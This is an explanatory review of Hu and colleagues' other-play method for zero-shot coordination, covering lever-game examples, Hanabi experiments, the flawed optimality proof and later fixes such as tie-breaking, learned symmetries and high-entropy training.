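# Critiques of Hengyuan Hu's other-play: label-free coordination and symmetry assumptions

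## What other-play does and why it was said to be optimal

Other-play is a method for training artificial agents to cooperate with partners they have never met. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced both the method and the problem it was built for. In zero-shot coordination, two agents from separate training runs must do well together at their first meeting, with no practice or conversation beforehand. Cars from rival makers face a similar problem on the road; *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Waymo, Tesla and Wayve. It defines the problem essentially as the 2020 paper did: the designers may agree in advance on a general rule for training, but they may not share the trained agents or tune the rule to a particular game.

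The problem predates machine learning. In Thomas Schelling's well-known version, two friends who have lost each other in New York must each decide where to go to meet. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, characterised optimal play for players who share a goal, face the same coordination game repeatedly, and cannot tell which of several equilibria a partner will choose. Other-play extended the problem to neural networks and to games far too large to solve by hand.

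The formal setting is a Dec-POMDP (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process), the standard model of a cooperative game in which each player sees only part of what is happening. It specifies the possible states of the game, the actions available to each player, what each player observes, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward that all players share. A local policy is a rule, possibly randomised, for how one player acts given everything that player has observed and done so far. A joint policy π consists of one local policy per player. Its return is the total reward over an episode (one complete play of the game), and J(π) is its average return.

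Designers usually train such agents by self-play, in which the agents practise with each other until they score well together. The self-play score is their average return with those partners. To get the cross-play score, a researcher pairs player one from one training run with player two from another, repeats this with the runs swapped, and averages the returns. The two scores can differ widely because agents in self-play pick up conventions, which are choices or meanings that work only if the partner has adopted them too. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that must avoid each other. Each self-play team settles on swerving left or swerving right, so robots from different teams crash half the time.

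### The lever game

Most of the intuition comes from an example with two players and ten levers. The players each earn a reward of 1 if they pull the same one of the first nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. Players trained together through self-play learn to pull the same one of the nine, say lever 4, and earn 1 every time. But a second training run could just as easily settle on lever 7, so players from separate runs match with probability 1/9 and earn about 0.11 on average. If both pull the tenth lever, they earn 0.9. The tenth lever is therefore the better choice for players who haven't trained together, because it is the only one either player can single out without relying on labels.

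If both players saw the levers numbered in the same order, they could earn the full 1 by each pulling the lowest-numbered lever that pays 1. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* rules this out by assuming that players know the rules and payoffs but share no labels for states, actions or observations.

Without labels, the nine levers are interchangeable, or symmetric. A symmetry of a Dec-POMDP is a relabelling of its states, actions and observations that leaves the starting conditions, dynamics, observation function and rewards unchanged. Any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry (there are 9! = 362,880), and none moves the 0.9 lever. Applying a symmetry φ to a policy π gives φ(π), the same strategy under the new names. For example, a symmetry can turn "always lever 4" into "always lever 7". Each of these policies earns 1 in self-play, but they earn 0 when paired with each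 other.

### Training with a relabelled partner

Self-play searches for the joint policy with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Other-play relabels one of the players first:

J_OP(π) = E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

Here E_φ is the average over all the symmetries φ of the game, each equally likely. "Always lever 4" has an other-play value of 1/9, because a random reshuffling leaves the partner on lever 4 only one time in nine. "Always the 0.9 lever" has a value of 0.9. Randomizing between the 0.9 lever and the other nine does not help, because players who each choose the 0.9 lever with probability p get 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9, which is highest at p = 1.

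*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller game in which a clash loses points. Each player has three actions. The players get 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and get 1 whenever at least one of them chooses the third. The only nontrivial symmetry swaps the first two actions. "Always the first" scores 2 in self-play, but under other-play half the partners have swapped, so its value is the average of 2 and −2, which is 0. "Always the third" scores 1 either way, so other-play selects it despite its lower self-play score. Both this policy and "always the 0.9 lever" are symmetry-equivariant, meaning that no symmetry of the game changes them.

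Other-play modifies an existing self-play algorithm in only one way. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random symmetry. For the rest of the episode, it uses that symmetry to relabel everything player two observes, and translates player two's actions back before carrying them out. An agent that ties a secret meaning to a particular label gets poor rewards because its partner keeps seeing that label as something else, so over many episodes the agent stops doing this.

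It may look lopsided to relabel only one player, but it makes no difference. Relabelling both players in the same way never changes the return, since a symmetry leaves the game as it was. So for any further symmetry ψ,

E_φ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) = E_ψ E_φ J(ψ(π₁), ψ(φ(π₂))) = E_ψ E_χ J(ψ(π₁), χ(π₂))

The last step holds because, if φ is equally likely to be any symmetry, then φ followed by ψ, written χ, is also equally likely to be any symmetry, whatever ψ is. On the right-hand side, each player independently plays a random relabelling of its own local policy. The other-play value of a joint policy therefore equals the return two players get when each uses the uniform mixture of all relabelled versions of its part. The optimality argument depends on this equality.

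### Hanabi

The main test in 2020 was Hanabi, a cooperative card game that Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) had proposed as a benchmark in *The Hanabi Challenge*. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. This is hard because players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards a card, or uses one of eight shared information tokens to give a hint. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out all of a partner's cards that match it. The team regains a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. Playing a card out of order loses the team one of its three lives, and losing all three ends the game. The team scores a point per card on the stacks, up to 25, although *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) notes that some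 shuffles of the deck make 25 impossible.

Bard and colleagues calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify 25 playable cards, so good teams use hints to convey more than their literal content. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hint that a card is green. The card is green no matter who gives the hint. If the partners have agreed to point out a colour only when the card is playable, the hint also means "play this", but a partner who wasn't part of the agreement will miss that second meaning.

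Permuting the five colours leaves the rules of Hanabi unchanged, which gives the 5! = 120 symmetries used in the original other-play experiments. In a later experiment described in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), one of the two players always sees and acts on permuted colours, with a new permutation for each episode. Agents trained this way tend to settle on hints by rank. One player points out the rank of a playable card, and the other will often play it without knowing its colour.

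The base algorithm in 2020 was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), from Hu and Foerster's *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Learning agents have to try random moves, which are hard for a partner to interpret. During training only, SAD lets the partner see both the move the agent made and the move it currently rates highest. Some of the 2020 agents also had an auxiliary task made for Hanabi, predicting whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown. For each method, the team trained 12 models (four network designs with three random seeds each) and had every pair play 10,000 games.

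| Method | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.02 | 23.97 |
| SAD with other-play | 15.32 | 18.28 | 23.93 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 17.65 | 21.09 | 24.09 |
| SAD with both | 22.07 | 22.49 | 24.06 |

All the methods scored about the same in self-play, so self-play scores alone could not have distinguished them. In cross-play, other-play raised the base method's score by almost 13 points. The auxiliary task alone raised it slightly more, though it has nothing to do with symmetry; Hu and colleagues thought it pushed agents to act on what hints literally reveal. Adding other-play to the auxiliary task gained another 4.4 points. Forkel and colleagues have since surpassed these scores, getting close to perfect cross-play in Hanabi from a standard algorithm with an unusually high setting for randomness in training.

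With other-play alone, agents still scored more than eight points higher in self-play than in cross-play. Agents from different runs cooperated almost perfectly when they had the smallest networks, but with larger networks different strategies appeared and cross-play scores fell. In one bad pairing, an agent used every colour hint, whatever the colour, to mean "play your fifth card". Permuting the colours cannot break this convention because it treats all colours alike. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports this as a way secret conventions could survive the method.

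They also reported what had failed. One family of methods trains each new agent as a best response (the highest-scoring policy against a given partner or mix of partners) to simpler agents before it, starting from one that moves at random. Its cross-play scores never reached 7. Training several agents together in a population did better, with about 20 points between two populations, but those agents still broke the colour symmetry in incompatible ways and scored well mainly because they seldom gave colour hints. (The populations also varied less in design than the 12 models above, so the numbers are not directly comparable.)

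Finally, twenty members of a board game club, familiar with Hanabi but not experts, each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a published self-play agent. Nobody told them anything about either agent. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, and the order of the agents alternated. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. On matched decks, the other-play agent won 15 of 20 comparisons, tied 2 and lost 3 (p = 0.004).

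Those scores include points kept by teams that lost all their lives, which would score zero under the published rules of Hanabi. The self-play agent was a credible baseline, averaging 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed. A good cross-play score among near-copies is evidently a poor guide to how well an agent plays with humans. The authors called the results preliminary and wrote that other-play was no "silver bullet" for zero-shot coordination.

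### The optimality argument

The experiments could at most show that other-play works well, but the theoretical part of the paper made a stronger claim. It considers several designers who will each build an agent for games they do not yet know and who cannot coordinate beforehand. The question is "what learning rule should these designers agree on?" Later papers call the designers principals. Each principal trains a full joint policy and keeps one player from it, and the kept players then play together. Choosing a learning rule is itself a move in a larger game, and a meta-equilibrium is a set of choices from which no principal gains by switching alone. The paper claimed that, with two principals, the best possible meta-equilibrium is for both to use other-play.

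The word "best" is needed because a meta-equilibrium can be bad. In the lever game, suppose both principals use a rule that picks at random among the nine 1.0 levers. Each earns 1/9 on average, and neither can improve alone, since a player who switches to the 0.9 lever never matches the other and earns nothing. This is also a meta-equilibrium, but its expected payoff is about an eighth of what each would earn if both chose the 0.9 lever.

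The proof is short, and Treutlein and colleagues describe it as informal. A principal who trains a policy π cannot ensure that the other principal ends up with π rather than a relabelled version φ(π), because the two share no labels. Each player therefore effectively faces a uniform mixture of relabelled partners. By the equality derived above, the return is then the other-play value J_OP(π). Other-play picks the policy that maximizes this value, so no rule that both principals adopt can achieve a higher return. A principal also cannot gain by switching alone to another policy σ, because the new pair (σ₁, π₂) is still a joint policy, and its other-play value cannot exceed the maximum.

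The argument depends on several assumptions holding together. The most important is that the players share no labels, because this turns a definite policy into a random relabelling of it. The other-play paper relied on an intuitive notion of "no labels" without defining it.

The principals must also know the same symmetries of the game, which the paper takes as given. This seems harmless for Hanabi, although even there the paper has to specify that players have no side information about the colours. It suggests that discovering symmetries could be a separate optimisation problem and leaves that for later work. Some later methods do not need a list of symmetries.

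The optimality proof also assumes that the partner uses other-play. An equilibrium means only that no other rule does better against a partner who follows it. If a self-play partner pulls one of the nine levers worth 1, the 0.9 lever earns nothing, while a random guess among the nine earns 1/9 on average. The 20 people from the board game club were not following other-play either, so their results are evidence about how humans play Hanabi, and the proof does not cover them.

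The proof's remaining premise, which the paper never states, is that other-play picks a single policy, up to relabelling. If a game has two other-play-optimal policies that are not relabelled versions of each other, two principals can both follow the rule, choose different policies, and fail to coordinate. Treutlein and colleagues noticed the gap a year later and found a two-round version of the lever game where this happens. This is the main objection to the optimality claim, and Foerster co-wrote both papers.

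## The proof that other-play is not optimal

Treutlein and colleagues defined the "no labels" condition that the 2020 proof had left informal. They then modeled the designers' situation as a formal game, worked out the highest score any shared rule could reach, and found that other-play can score lower.

### The label-free coordination game

Two Dec-POMDPs are isomorphic if renaming the players, states, actions and observations of one turns it into the other. For example, the lever game in which lever 10 gives a reward of 0.9 is isomorphic to a version in which lever 1 gives that reward. A symmetry is the special case where the renaming leaves the game unchanged.

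The label-free coordination game starts from some Dec-POMDP D and has one principal for each of D's players. With two players it goes like this:

1. Each principal receives its own copy of D with random labels. The labels are always whole numbers starting from 1, so the principals share a format but not a numbering.
2. Each principal runs a learning algorithm on its copy and gets a joint policy. Choosing the algorithm is the principal's only move.
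3. Both joint policies are translated back into D's own labels. If there are several correct translations, chance picks one.
4. Player one from the first principal's joint policy plays D with player two from the second principal's. Both principals receive the average return.

If the algorithms σ₁ and σ₂ lead to the translated joint policies π and ρ, the payoff is

U(σ₁, σ₂) = E [ J(π₁, ρ₂) ]

where the average covers the random labels, the random translations and any randomness in training. The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm σ with the highest U(σ, σ), which is the payoff when both principals use it.

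Symmetries matter at step 3. In the original lever game, "always lever 4" could be translated as "always" followed by any of the nine equal levers, because every way of matching up the nine is a correct translation. The 2020 proof assumed this random relabelling.

Treutlein and colleagues also count swapping the players as a symmetry, which the 2020 paper did not. If two players have identical roles, principals without shared labels cannot agree that "player one" should give way. As a result, the best policy may have to be random. Suppose two interchangeable players earn 1 for choosing different actions, lose ½ if both choose the first action and lose 1 if both choose the second. If each chooses the first action with probability 4/7, they average 1/7, while no deterministic joint policy has an other-play value above 1/8. Self-play in any Dec-POMDP has a deterministic optimum, so the 2020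 paper's method of running self-play on a relabelled game no longer works in general. The team instead trained directly on the objective that includes player swaps.

### Two levers, two rounds

The counterexample is a lever game with two levers and two rounds. In each round the players get 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't. Before the second round, each sees which lever the other pulled. Players trained together could pull the same lever twice and earn 2.

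Without labels, the players can only choose at random in the first round, so they earn 0 on average. If they happen to match, both can now identify the lever they pulled and, because there are only two, the one they didn't. They can then both repeat or both switch, and either plan guarantees a payoff of 1 in the second round.

After a mismatch they have nothing to go on. The players are interchangeable, so neither stands out as the one who should switch. If each repeats with probability q, their average reward in the second round is −(2q − 1)². That is at most 0, which they get by choosing at random. The total for either plan is

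½(1 + 1) + ½(−1 + 0) = ½

No policy has a higher other-play value than this. But if a player who repeats after a match meets one who switches, they always fail in the second round after succeeding in the first. They score

½(1 − 1) + ½(−1 + 0) = −½

Random relabelling cannot remove this clash, because each relabelling lasts for the whole episode and "pull the same lever again" means the same thing whatever the levers are called. Other-play gives "both repeat" and "both switch" equal value, so it cannot choose between them. With ten equal levers instead of two, the tie disappears. After a match, the players cannot tell the nine unpulled levers apart, so repeating is the only plan that works.

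Now suppose that a share p of training runs learns "repeat" and the rest learn "switch". Two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)² and clash with probability 2p(1 − p), so their expected score is

½[p² + (1 − p)²] − ½ · 2p(1 − p) = ½(2p − 1)²

At p = ½ this is zero, no better than pulling levers at random in both rounds.

Treutlein and colleagues state the general result in Theorem 7. Any algorithm that learns both policies in this game counts as an other-play algorithm, since everything it learns is other-play-optimal, yet it does not solve the label-free coordination problem. It only has to learn each policy some of the time, possibly under different labels. Sharing a random seed therefore does not fix the problem, because an algorithm with a fixed seed may still learn "repeat" under one numbering and "switch" under another.

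### Where the 2020 proof went wrong

The 2020 proof correctly shows that if all principals use the same rule, they cannot earn more than the highest other-play value. The mistake was to assume that principals who use other-play will reach that value. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* refers to "the" mixture of relabelled policies with the highest return, as though there were only one, but the two-round game has two.

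The claim that other-play is an equilibrium fails for the same reason. Suppose three quarters of other-play runs learn "repeat". Two principals who both train this way average ½(0.5)² = 0.125. If one switches to an algorithm that always learns "repeat", the average rises to 0.25, so a principal can gain by switching alone.

An algorithm that always learns "repeat" is a form of other-play and is optimal in this game, so the theorem doesn't rule out every version of the method. It shows that principals who agree to "use other-play" may still have to choose between versions, with no way to coordinate that choice.

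### Other-play with tie-breaking

Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking function so that the principals agree on how to choose. The function gives every policy a number that must not depend on the labels, and only policies that are equivalent under relabelling may get the same number. Each principal then chooses the other-play-optimal policy with the highest number.

One such function could favour policies in which a player's moves are more strongly correlated, which would select "repeat". They built a cruder version, in which a principal trains several policies with other-play and simulates 2,048 episodes of each. The program then rewrites each episode to keep only the pattern of repetition. The first lever a player pulls becomes 0 and the next new one becomes 1, so pulling lever 2 twice and pulling lever 1 twice both become "0, 0", while pulling one and then the other becomes "0,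 1". A neural network with fixed random weights turns each rewritten episode into a number, and the policy's score is the average of these numbers over both orderings of the players. The network needs no training, but every principal must use the same one.

Theorem 8 says that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal in the label-free coordination problem, and that it is an equilibrium for every principal to use it. The best attainable payoff is exactly the highest other-play value:

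max U(σ, σ) = max J_OP(π)

Because the tie-breaking function ignores labels, every principal picks an equivalent policy whatever copy of the game it receives, and equivalent policies earn the full other-play value together. No shared rule can do better, because the upper bound from the 2020 proof still holds in the formal game. The rule is also an equilibrium because the principals share a payoff. If one principal could gain by deviating, all of them could gain by deviating with some small probability, so the rule would not be optimal.

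They tested the method on the two-round game and on an "asymmetric" lever game with three levers and three rounds. In each of the first two rounds of the asymmetric game, players get 1 for matching on lever one or lever two and −1 otherwise. In the third, they get 1 if player one pulls lever three, whatever player two does. Because of this third round, no symmetry swaps the players, so after a first-round mismatch a policy can specify which player switches levers and which stays. The first round is worth 0 on average and each later round is worth a guaranteed 1, so the other-play value is 2.

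That leaves four optimal policies, since after a match the players either repeat or switch, and after a mismatch either player one or player two moves. Agents that differ on one of these choices score 1 together, and agents that differ on both score 0.

For each game the team trained 320 policies with other-play and divided them into 10 sets of 32, with each set standing in for one independent run. They then let the tie-breaking function choose from part or all of each set, and repeated this with 20 different random networks. The average cross-play scores were:

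| Policies to choose from | Two-round game | Asymmetric game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain other-play) | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 1.96 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.97 |
| Theoretical best | 0.50 | 2.00 |

In the two-round game, the 320 runs split 51% to 49% between two kinds of policy, which is nearly the worst case for plain other-play. Eight policies per set were enough to fix this, because a set of eight will almost always contain both kinds. Larger games could be much harder, because the method requires each principal's sample to include the same top-ranked policy, and these games had only two and four kinds to find.

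### Do ties explain the Hanabi results?

In Hanabi, plain other-play left a gap of more than eight points between self-play and cross-play scores. Treutlein and colleagues suggested that ties may also explain this gap. If so, the gap comes from the algorithm itself, and better optimisation would not remove it. They did not test this with experiments in Hanabi.

The best evidence for the idea is the colour-blind convention from the 2020 experiments, in which any colour hint meant "play your fifth card". The agent that used it was the worst partner for the strongest plain other-play agent. Permuting the colours would also leave unchanged a rule that every colour hint means "play your fourth card". If the two rules led to the same score, they would be tied just as "repeat" and "switch" are. Hu and colleagues blamed this result on how they had implemented other-play in Hanabi. Their explanation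 is compatible with a tie because they permuted only the colours.

Still, neither paper shows that the clashing agents were optimal under other-play, or even equally good. If the ties are in the game itself, it is also odd that agents with the smallest networks cooperated almost perfectly with each other. Perhaps small networks tend to learn the same one of the tied conventions, or perhaps the larger ones reached different imperfect solutions. Another possible explanation is that Hanabi has symmetries beyond its colours. The tie explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is one odd convention and a theorem about much smaller games.

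### Why the authors rejected their own solution

Treutlein and colleagues proved their method optimal but argued that it does not solve zero-shot coordination. The principals must all use the same random network, whose ranking of policies is unrelated to how sensible they are. In the two-round game, only 4 of the 20 networks ranked "repeat" above "switch". With the other 16, two players who had just found a lever that worked would both abandon it. Switching succeeds only with a partner who has the same network, and zero-shot coordination was meant to exclude that kind of prior agreement.

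They allow that it could be useful in practice. Where joint training is impossible, for instance, a central authority might recommend one tie-breaking function to everybody, though the authority would then be doing the coordinating.

In the asymmetric game, Treutlein and colleagues think every other-play-optimal policy is wrong. All four policies name a player to switch after a mismatch, and Treutlein and colleagues regard the choice of player as arbitrary. They would prefer both players to choose at random between the first two levers. That lowers the second-round average after a mismatch from 1 to 0, so the whole game is worth 0 + ½ + 1 = 1.5. No tie-breaking function can select this policy, since it isn't among the tied ones. No other solution to the label-free coordination problem would learn it either, because the four optimal policies score 2. Treutlein and colleagues therefore object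 to the formal problem itself, which rewards conventions that principals could not reasonably be expected to share.

Randomising does not raise the average score compared with leaving the tie unbroken. If half of all agents expect player one to switch and half expect player two to, and they agree about everything else, pairs score 2 half the time and 1 half the time, which again averages 1.5. The advantage of randomising is that the 1.5 no longer depends on which rule the partner follows after a mismatch.

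It is also debatable how arbitrary the choice is. Player two, who has no extra task, was the one to switch in about 60% of the training runs. One principal could argue that the player with less to do should give way, but another could just as easily argue that the busier player should take charge by moving first, which seems to support the authors' point that the choice is arbitrary.

### The revised problem

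Treutlein and colleagues proposed a different formulation of zero-shot coordination, in which principals may agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but cannot share code, parameters, random seeds or other implementation details. Each principal then writes their own version and trains an agent on a randomly chosen environment. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, later tested other-play in a similar way by pairing agents from varied implementations.

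The revised rules forbid a shared random network but might allow some tie-breaks. Principals may share natural biases, such as a preference for simplicity, and Treutlein and colleagues think this could justify "repeat" in the two-round game. Most people would probably find it more natural to stick with a lever that worked.

However, players do not always find the same choice natural. Hayler and colleagues had language models play a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. Alice can signal for free with a light, or pay 5 to let Bob see the animal. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10, so showing Bob the animal guarantees 5. In one failed game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that "light on" would usually mean cat, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 called "light on = dog" the natural convention. Telling models that their partner was a copy of themselves made coordination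 worse. GPT-5.2 came to rely on the light, and paid to show the animal about 5% of the time, down from about 75%.

That game has a safe option that other-play would find, and the models were choosing between labels, so we can learn little from it about a structural rule like "repeat what worked". But it does suggest that when a convention feels natural to a designer, that is weak evidence that a partner will share it.

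Hayler and colleagues also tried something close to the revised problem. They gave the models a shared text of general coordination principles, written in ordinary language and not tied to any particular game, and the models consistently took the safe 5. A few general principles seem to count as high-level ideas. But they also found that automatically optimised principles could outperform handwritten ones, and a text tuned for coordination scores and copied word for word to every agent starts to look like a shared parameter.

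Treutlein and colleagues concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and that their revised problem has no straightforward formal version. They leave the problem as a starting point for later work. Without a formal version, Theorem 8 has no counterpart for the revised problem, so nobody can yet say which rule would be optimal or whether other-play would come close.

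## Which symmetries count, and who supplies them

With or without a tie-breaking function, other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries before training starts. For Hanabi, the designers could write the list by hand, because anyone who knows the rules can see that the colours are interchangeable. Symmetries can be much harder to find in other games. Treutlein and colleagues point out that finding the symmetries of a Dec-POMDP is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes. Even that comparison applies to a game already written out state by state, which nobody could do for Hanabi, let alone for road traffic.

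A complete list of symmetries may also be too long to use. Hanabi's five colours have 120 permutations, but ten colours would have about 3.6 million. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, therefore trained agents on small subsets of the permutations. They then averaged each trained network over its subset, which makes it exactly equivariant under those permutations. With ten permutations, the agents averaged 16.08 in cross-play, compared with 15.32 for the 2020 other-play agents. A partial list therefore seems to do little harm in Hanabi, but this result doesn't settle which relabellings should count.

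### Too many symmetries or too few

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory of equilibrium selection also requires solutions that do not depend on labels, but it allows many more symmetries than other-play. It uses a "standard form" of a game, which splits each player into agents, one for every history the player might face. A symmetry can then rename each agent's actions separately.

Treutlein and colleagues show the effect in a lever game with ten equal levers and two rounds, where players get 1 for a match and −1 for a miss. Under other-play, players who match in the first round repeat their choice, and players who miss choose at random between the two levers they pulled. They average −0.8 in the first round and 0.1 in the second, for a total of −0.7. In the standard form, a symmetry can reshuffle the levers in the second round without changing the first, so "the lever we just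 pulled" no longer identifies a lever. The players have to choose at random in both rounds, for a total of −1.6. For the same reason, they could never learn what each other's messages mean, even if sending them carried no penalty.

With only two levers, these symmetries remove the tie between "repeat" and "switch" by ruling out both plans, which leaves the players with 0 instead of ½. Treutlein and colleagues ask whether there is a "Goldilocks" concept with enough symmetries to make tie-breaks unnecessary but not so many that players lose useful ways to coordinate.

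### Learning symmetries from good policies

*Expected Return Symmetries* proposes counting a relabelling of actions and observations as a symmetry if it turns every optimal exploratory policy into another optimal exploratory policy. An exploratory policy here gives every action some probability, with odds that rise exponentially with the action's expected return. Without the exploration condition, a relabelling could qualify even if it scrambled play in situations that optimal players never reach.

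Every ordinary symmetry is also an expected return symmetry, and so are some other relabellings. In one small game, two players receive a reward of 1 immediately if both choose the first action, the same reward one step later if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. Swapping the actions changes when the reward arrives, so the swap is not an ordinary symmetry. Ordinary other-play therefore gives both conventions a value of 1 and cannot choose between them. But the swap turns one optimal convention into the other, so it is an expected return symmetry. Once other-play includes it, every policy in this game has a value of ½, which correctly reflects the risk that the players choose different actions. However, including the swap also discards the difference in timing, which principals could have used to agree on the earlier reward and earn 1.

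The paper describes a trade-off between diversity and quality in the relabelled versions of a policy. They should be diverse enough to resemble the partners an agent might meet, but they should also be good policies, since there is no reason to prepare for partners that no sensible principal would train. Using only the identity relabelling gives ordinary self-play, which has no diversity. Allowing every rearrangement of policies amounts to training with a random partner.

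To find the symmetries, each principal first trains several policies by self-play and freezes them. It then picks a pair of actions to swap and trains a neural network to relabel the observations so that the frozen policies score as highly as possible. The principal repeats this for many swaps, keeps the relabellings that best preserve the score, and runs other-play with them. In Hanabi, each principal started with six policies, tried 64 random swaps and kept 11 relabellings. The base algorithm was independent PPO (IPPO), a standard method in which each agent learns separately from the shared reward.

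| Hanabi agents | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| Other-play, all 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| Other-play, 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

The 11 learned relabellings also met the quality condition fairly well. Applying them to finished agents lowered the agents' other-play value only from 23.59 to 23.34.

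The trade-off was much worse in OvercookedV2, a cooperative cooking game in which players have different information. In the one kitchen layout tested, the score with unfamiliar partners (cross-play) rose from 6.74 to 15.8, while the score with familiar partners (self-play) fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two narrowed mostly because self-play got worse.

The method worked in a two-round game with three levers, where all five principals recovered exactly the six permutations of the levers. After a miss in this game, the obvious next move is for both players to switch to the one lever that neither has pulled. With two levers the method still fails, because no relabelling of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch". The results also depend heavily on which self-play policies a principal starts from, so principals with different training code might learn different symmetries.

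### Removing conventions with randomness

Forkel and colleagues do not use a list of symmetries. Reinforcement learning often gives agents a bonus for keeping their choices random, or high in entropy, and the entropy coefficient α sets the size of the bonus. The team proved that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold for α above which training leads to the same symmetry-equivariant joint policy from any starting point.

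The bonus alone favours a single policy, choosing uniformly at random. If the bonus is large enough, it outweighs the rewards that would lead different runs to different conventions, so only one end point remains. Relabelling that end point by a symmetry must also give an end point, so it must give the same one.

The proof covers a learner that stores a separate number for each action in every possible history and follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. Real training uses neural networks and noisy gradient estimates. An earlier version of the paper extended the theorem to noisy steps, but the team withdrew the extension after finding a mistake in its proof, though they still think the claim is true. The theorem also requires a bonus that rewards randomness only in the current choice. If agents also gain from reaching situations where they can be random later, they may break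 a symmetry to get there, however large the bonus's coefficient.

A policy above the threshold may be so random that it scores badly, so after training the team makes each agent always take its most likely action. This works only if the agent has ranked its actions correctly. The team tested this with a version of the cat/dog game that Hayler and colleagues gave to language models. Alice can again signal with a light or give up points to show Bob the animal, and a guess still earns or loses 10 points, but here either player can also end the game for 1 point.

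Suppose showing the animal reduces the reward by 3. The two light codes earn 10 in self-play but −10 when paired with each other, so the best equivariant plan is to show the animal and earn 7. Training finds this plan at α = 8.1, although Bob is still quite random at that setting, according to the paper's formula for the end point. After seeing the animal, he names it correctly about 71% of the time, bails out 23% and guesses wrong 6%, for an average reward of about 6.7 before subtracting the 3. Alice therefore expects 3.7 from showing him the animal, which is more than she gets from bailing out. When both players switch to their most likely actions, they earn 7.

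Now suppose showing the animal costs 8. It is still the best equivariant plan, since a reliable pair would earn 2. But with Bob as random as before, it is worth about −1.3, so Alice learns to bail out. She would prefer showing the animal only if α were about 4 or less, and at low values of α training settles on one of the light codes.

In the two-round lever games, random play is always a possible end point, because if one player chooses at random in both rounds, no lever is better than another for the partner. By the theorem, it is the only end point when entropy is above the threshold. In theory, high entropy therefore has the same effect as Harsanyi and Selten's symmetries. It prevents the clash between "repeat" and "switch" with two levers, but with ten levers it also prevents players from repeating a successful choice.

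High entropy works far better in Hanabi than one would expect from these small games. With two players, raising the entropy coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 increased cross-play scores from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play scores fell from 24.51 to 24.48. With three players, cross-play scores rose from 3.57 to 24.28. Agents trained with somewhat different high coefficients also cooperated almost perfectly. This matters for Treutlein and colleagues' revised problem, in which principals may share an idea such as "use a lot of entropy" but not an exact parameter.

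### Another explanation for the Hanabi gap

The newer results support part of Treutlein and colleagues' suggestion that ties cause other-play's Hanabi gap, and cast doubt on the rest.

*Expected Return Symmetries* took the agents trained by other-play on all 120 colour symmetries and averaged each agent over those symmetries, which made them exactly equivariant under colour changes. Their median cross-play score rose only from 8.14 to 8.70, so their failure to coordinate was mostly not due to disagreement about particular colours. They probably differed in conventions that treat all colours alike, such as the rule that any colour hint means "play your fifth card". This fits the idea that Hanabi has many incompatible conventions of similar value, though it does not show that any two are exactly equal in value.

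However, Forkel and colleagues closed a nine-point gap by changing one training setting, which lowered the self-play score by 0.03 points. This suggests a rival explanation, that agents with too little randomness commit early to whatever convention they find. If so, the gap is largely an optimisation problem.

The two explanations are partly compatible. High entropy may work by drawing every run towards the same convention when several are good, which would make it a kind of tie-breaking. The experiment also used plain IPPO. Training other-play agents at the higher entropy coefficient would have been a more direct test, but the team did not do this. Still, the result means that better training may be able to close a gap of this size in Hanabi.

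### Building up from random play

Two earlier methods also don't need known symmetries. They start from a player that moves at random. In k-level reasoning, each level is a best response to the level below. This approach never reached 7 points in the 2020 trials. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* reported cross-play scores of 17.17 when levels were trained one at a time and 22.14 when they were trained together. Adding a final agent trained as a best response to the whole hierarchy raised the score to 23.29.

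Training the levels together helps because an agent with a fixed partner learns that partner's quirks. When the levels were trained one at a time, the top agents scored 22.77 with the level-four partner from their own run but 17.04 with level-four partners from other runs. When all levels were trained together, the two scores were 23.47 and 23.16. But even training them one at a time worked far better than it had in 2020, so other implementation differences must also have mattered.

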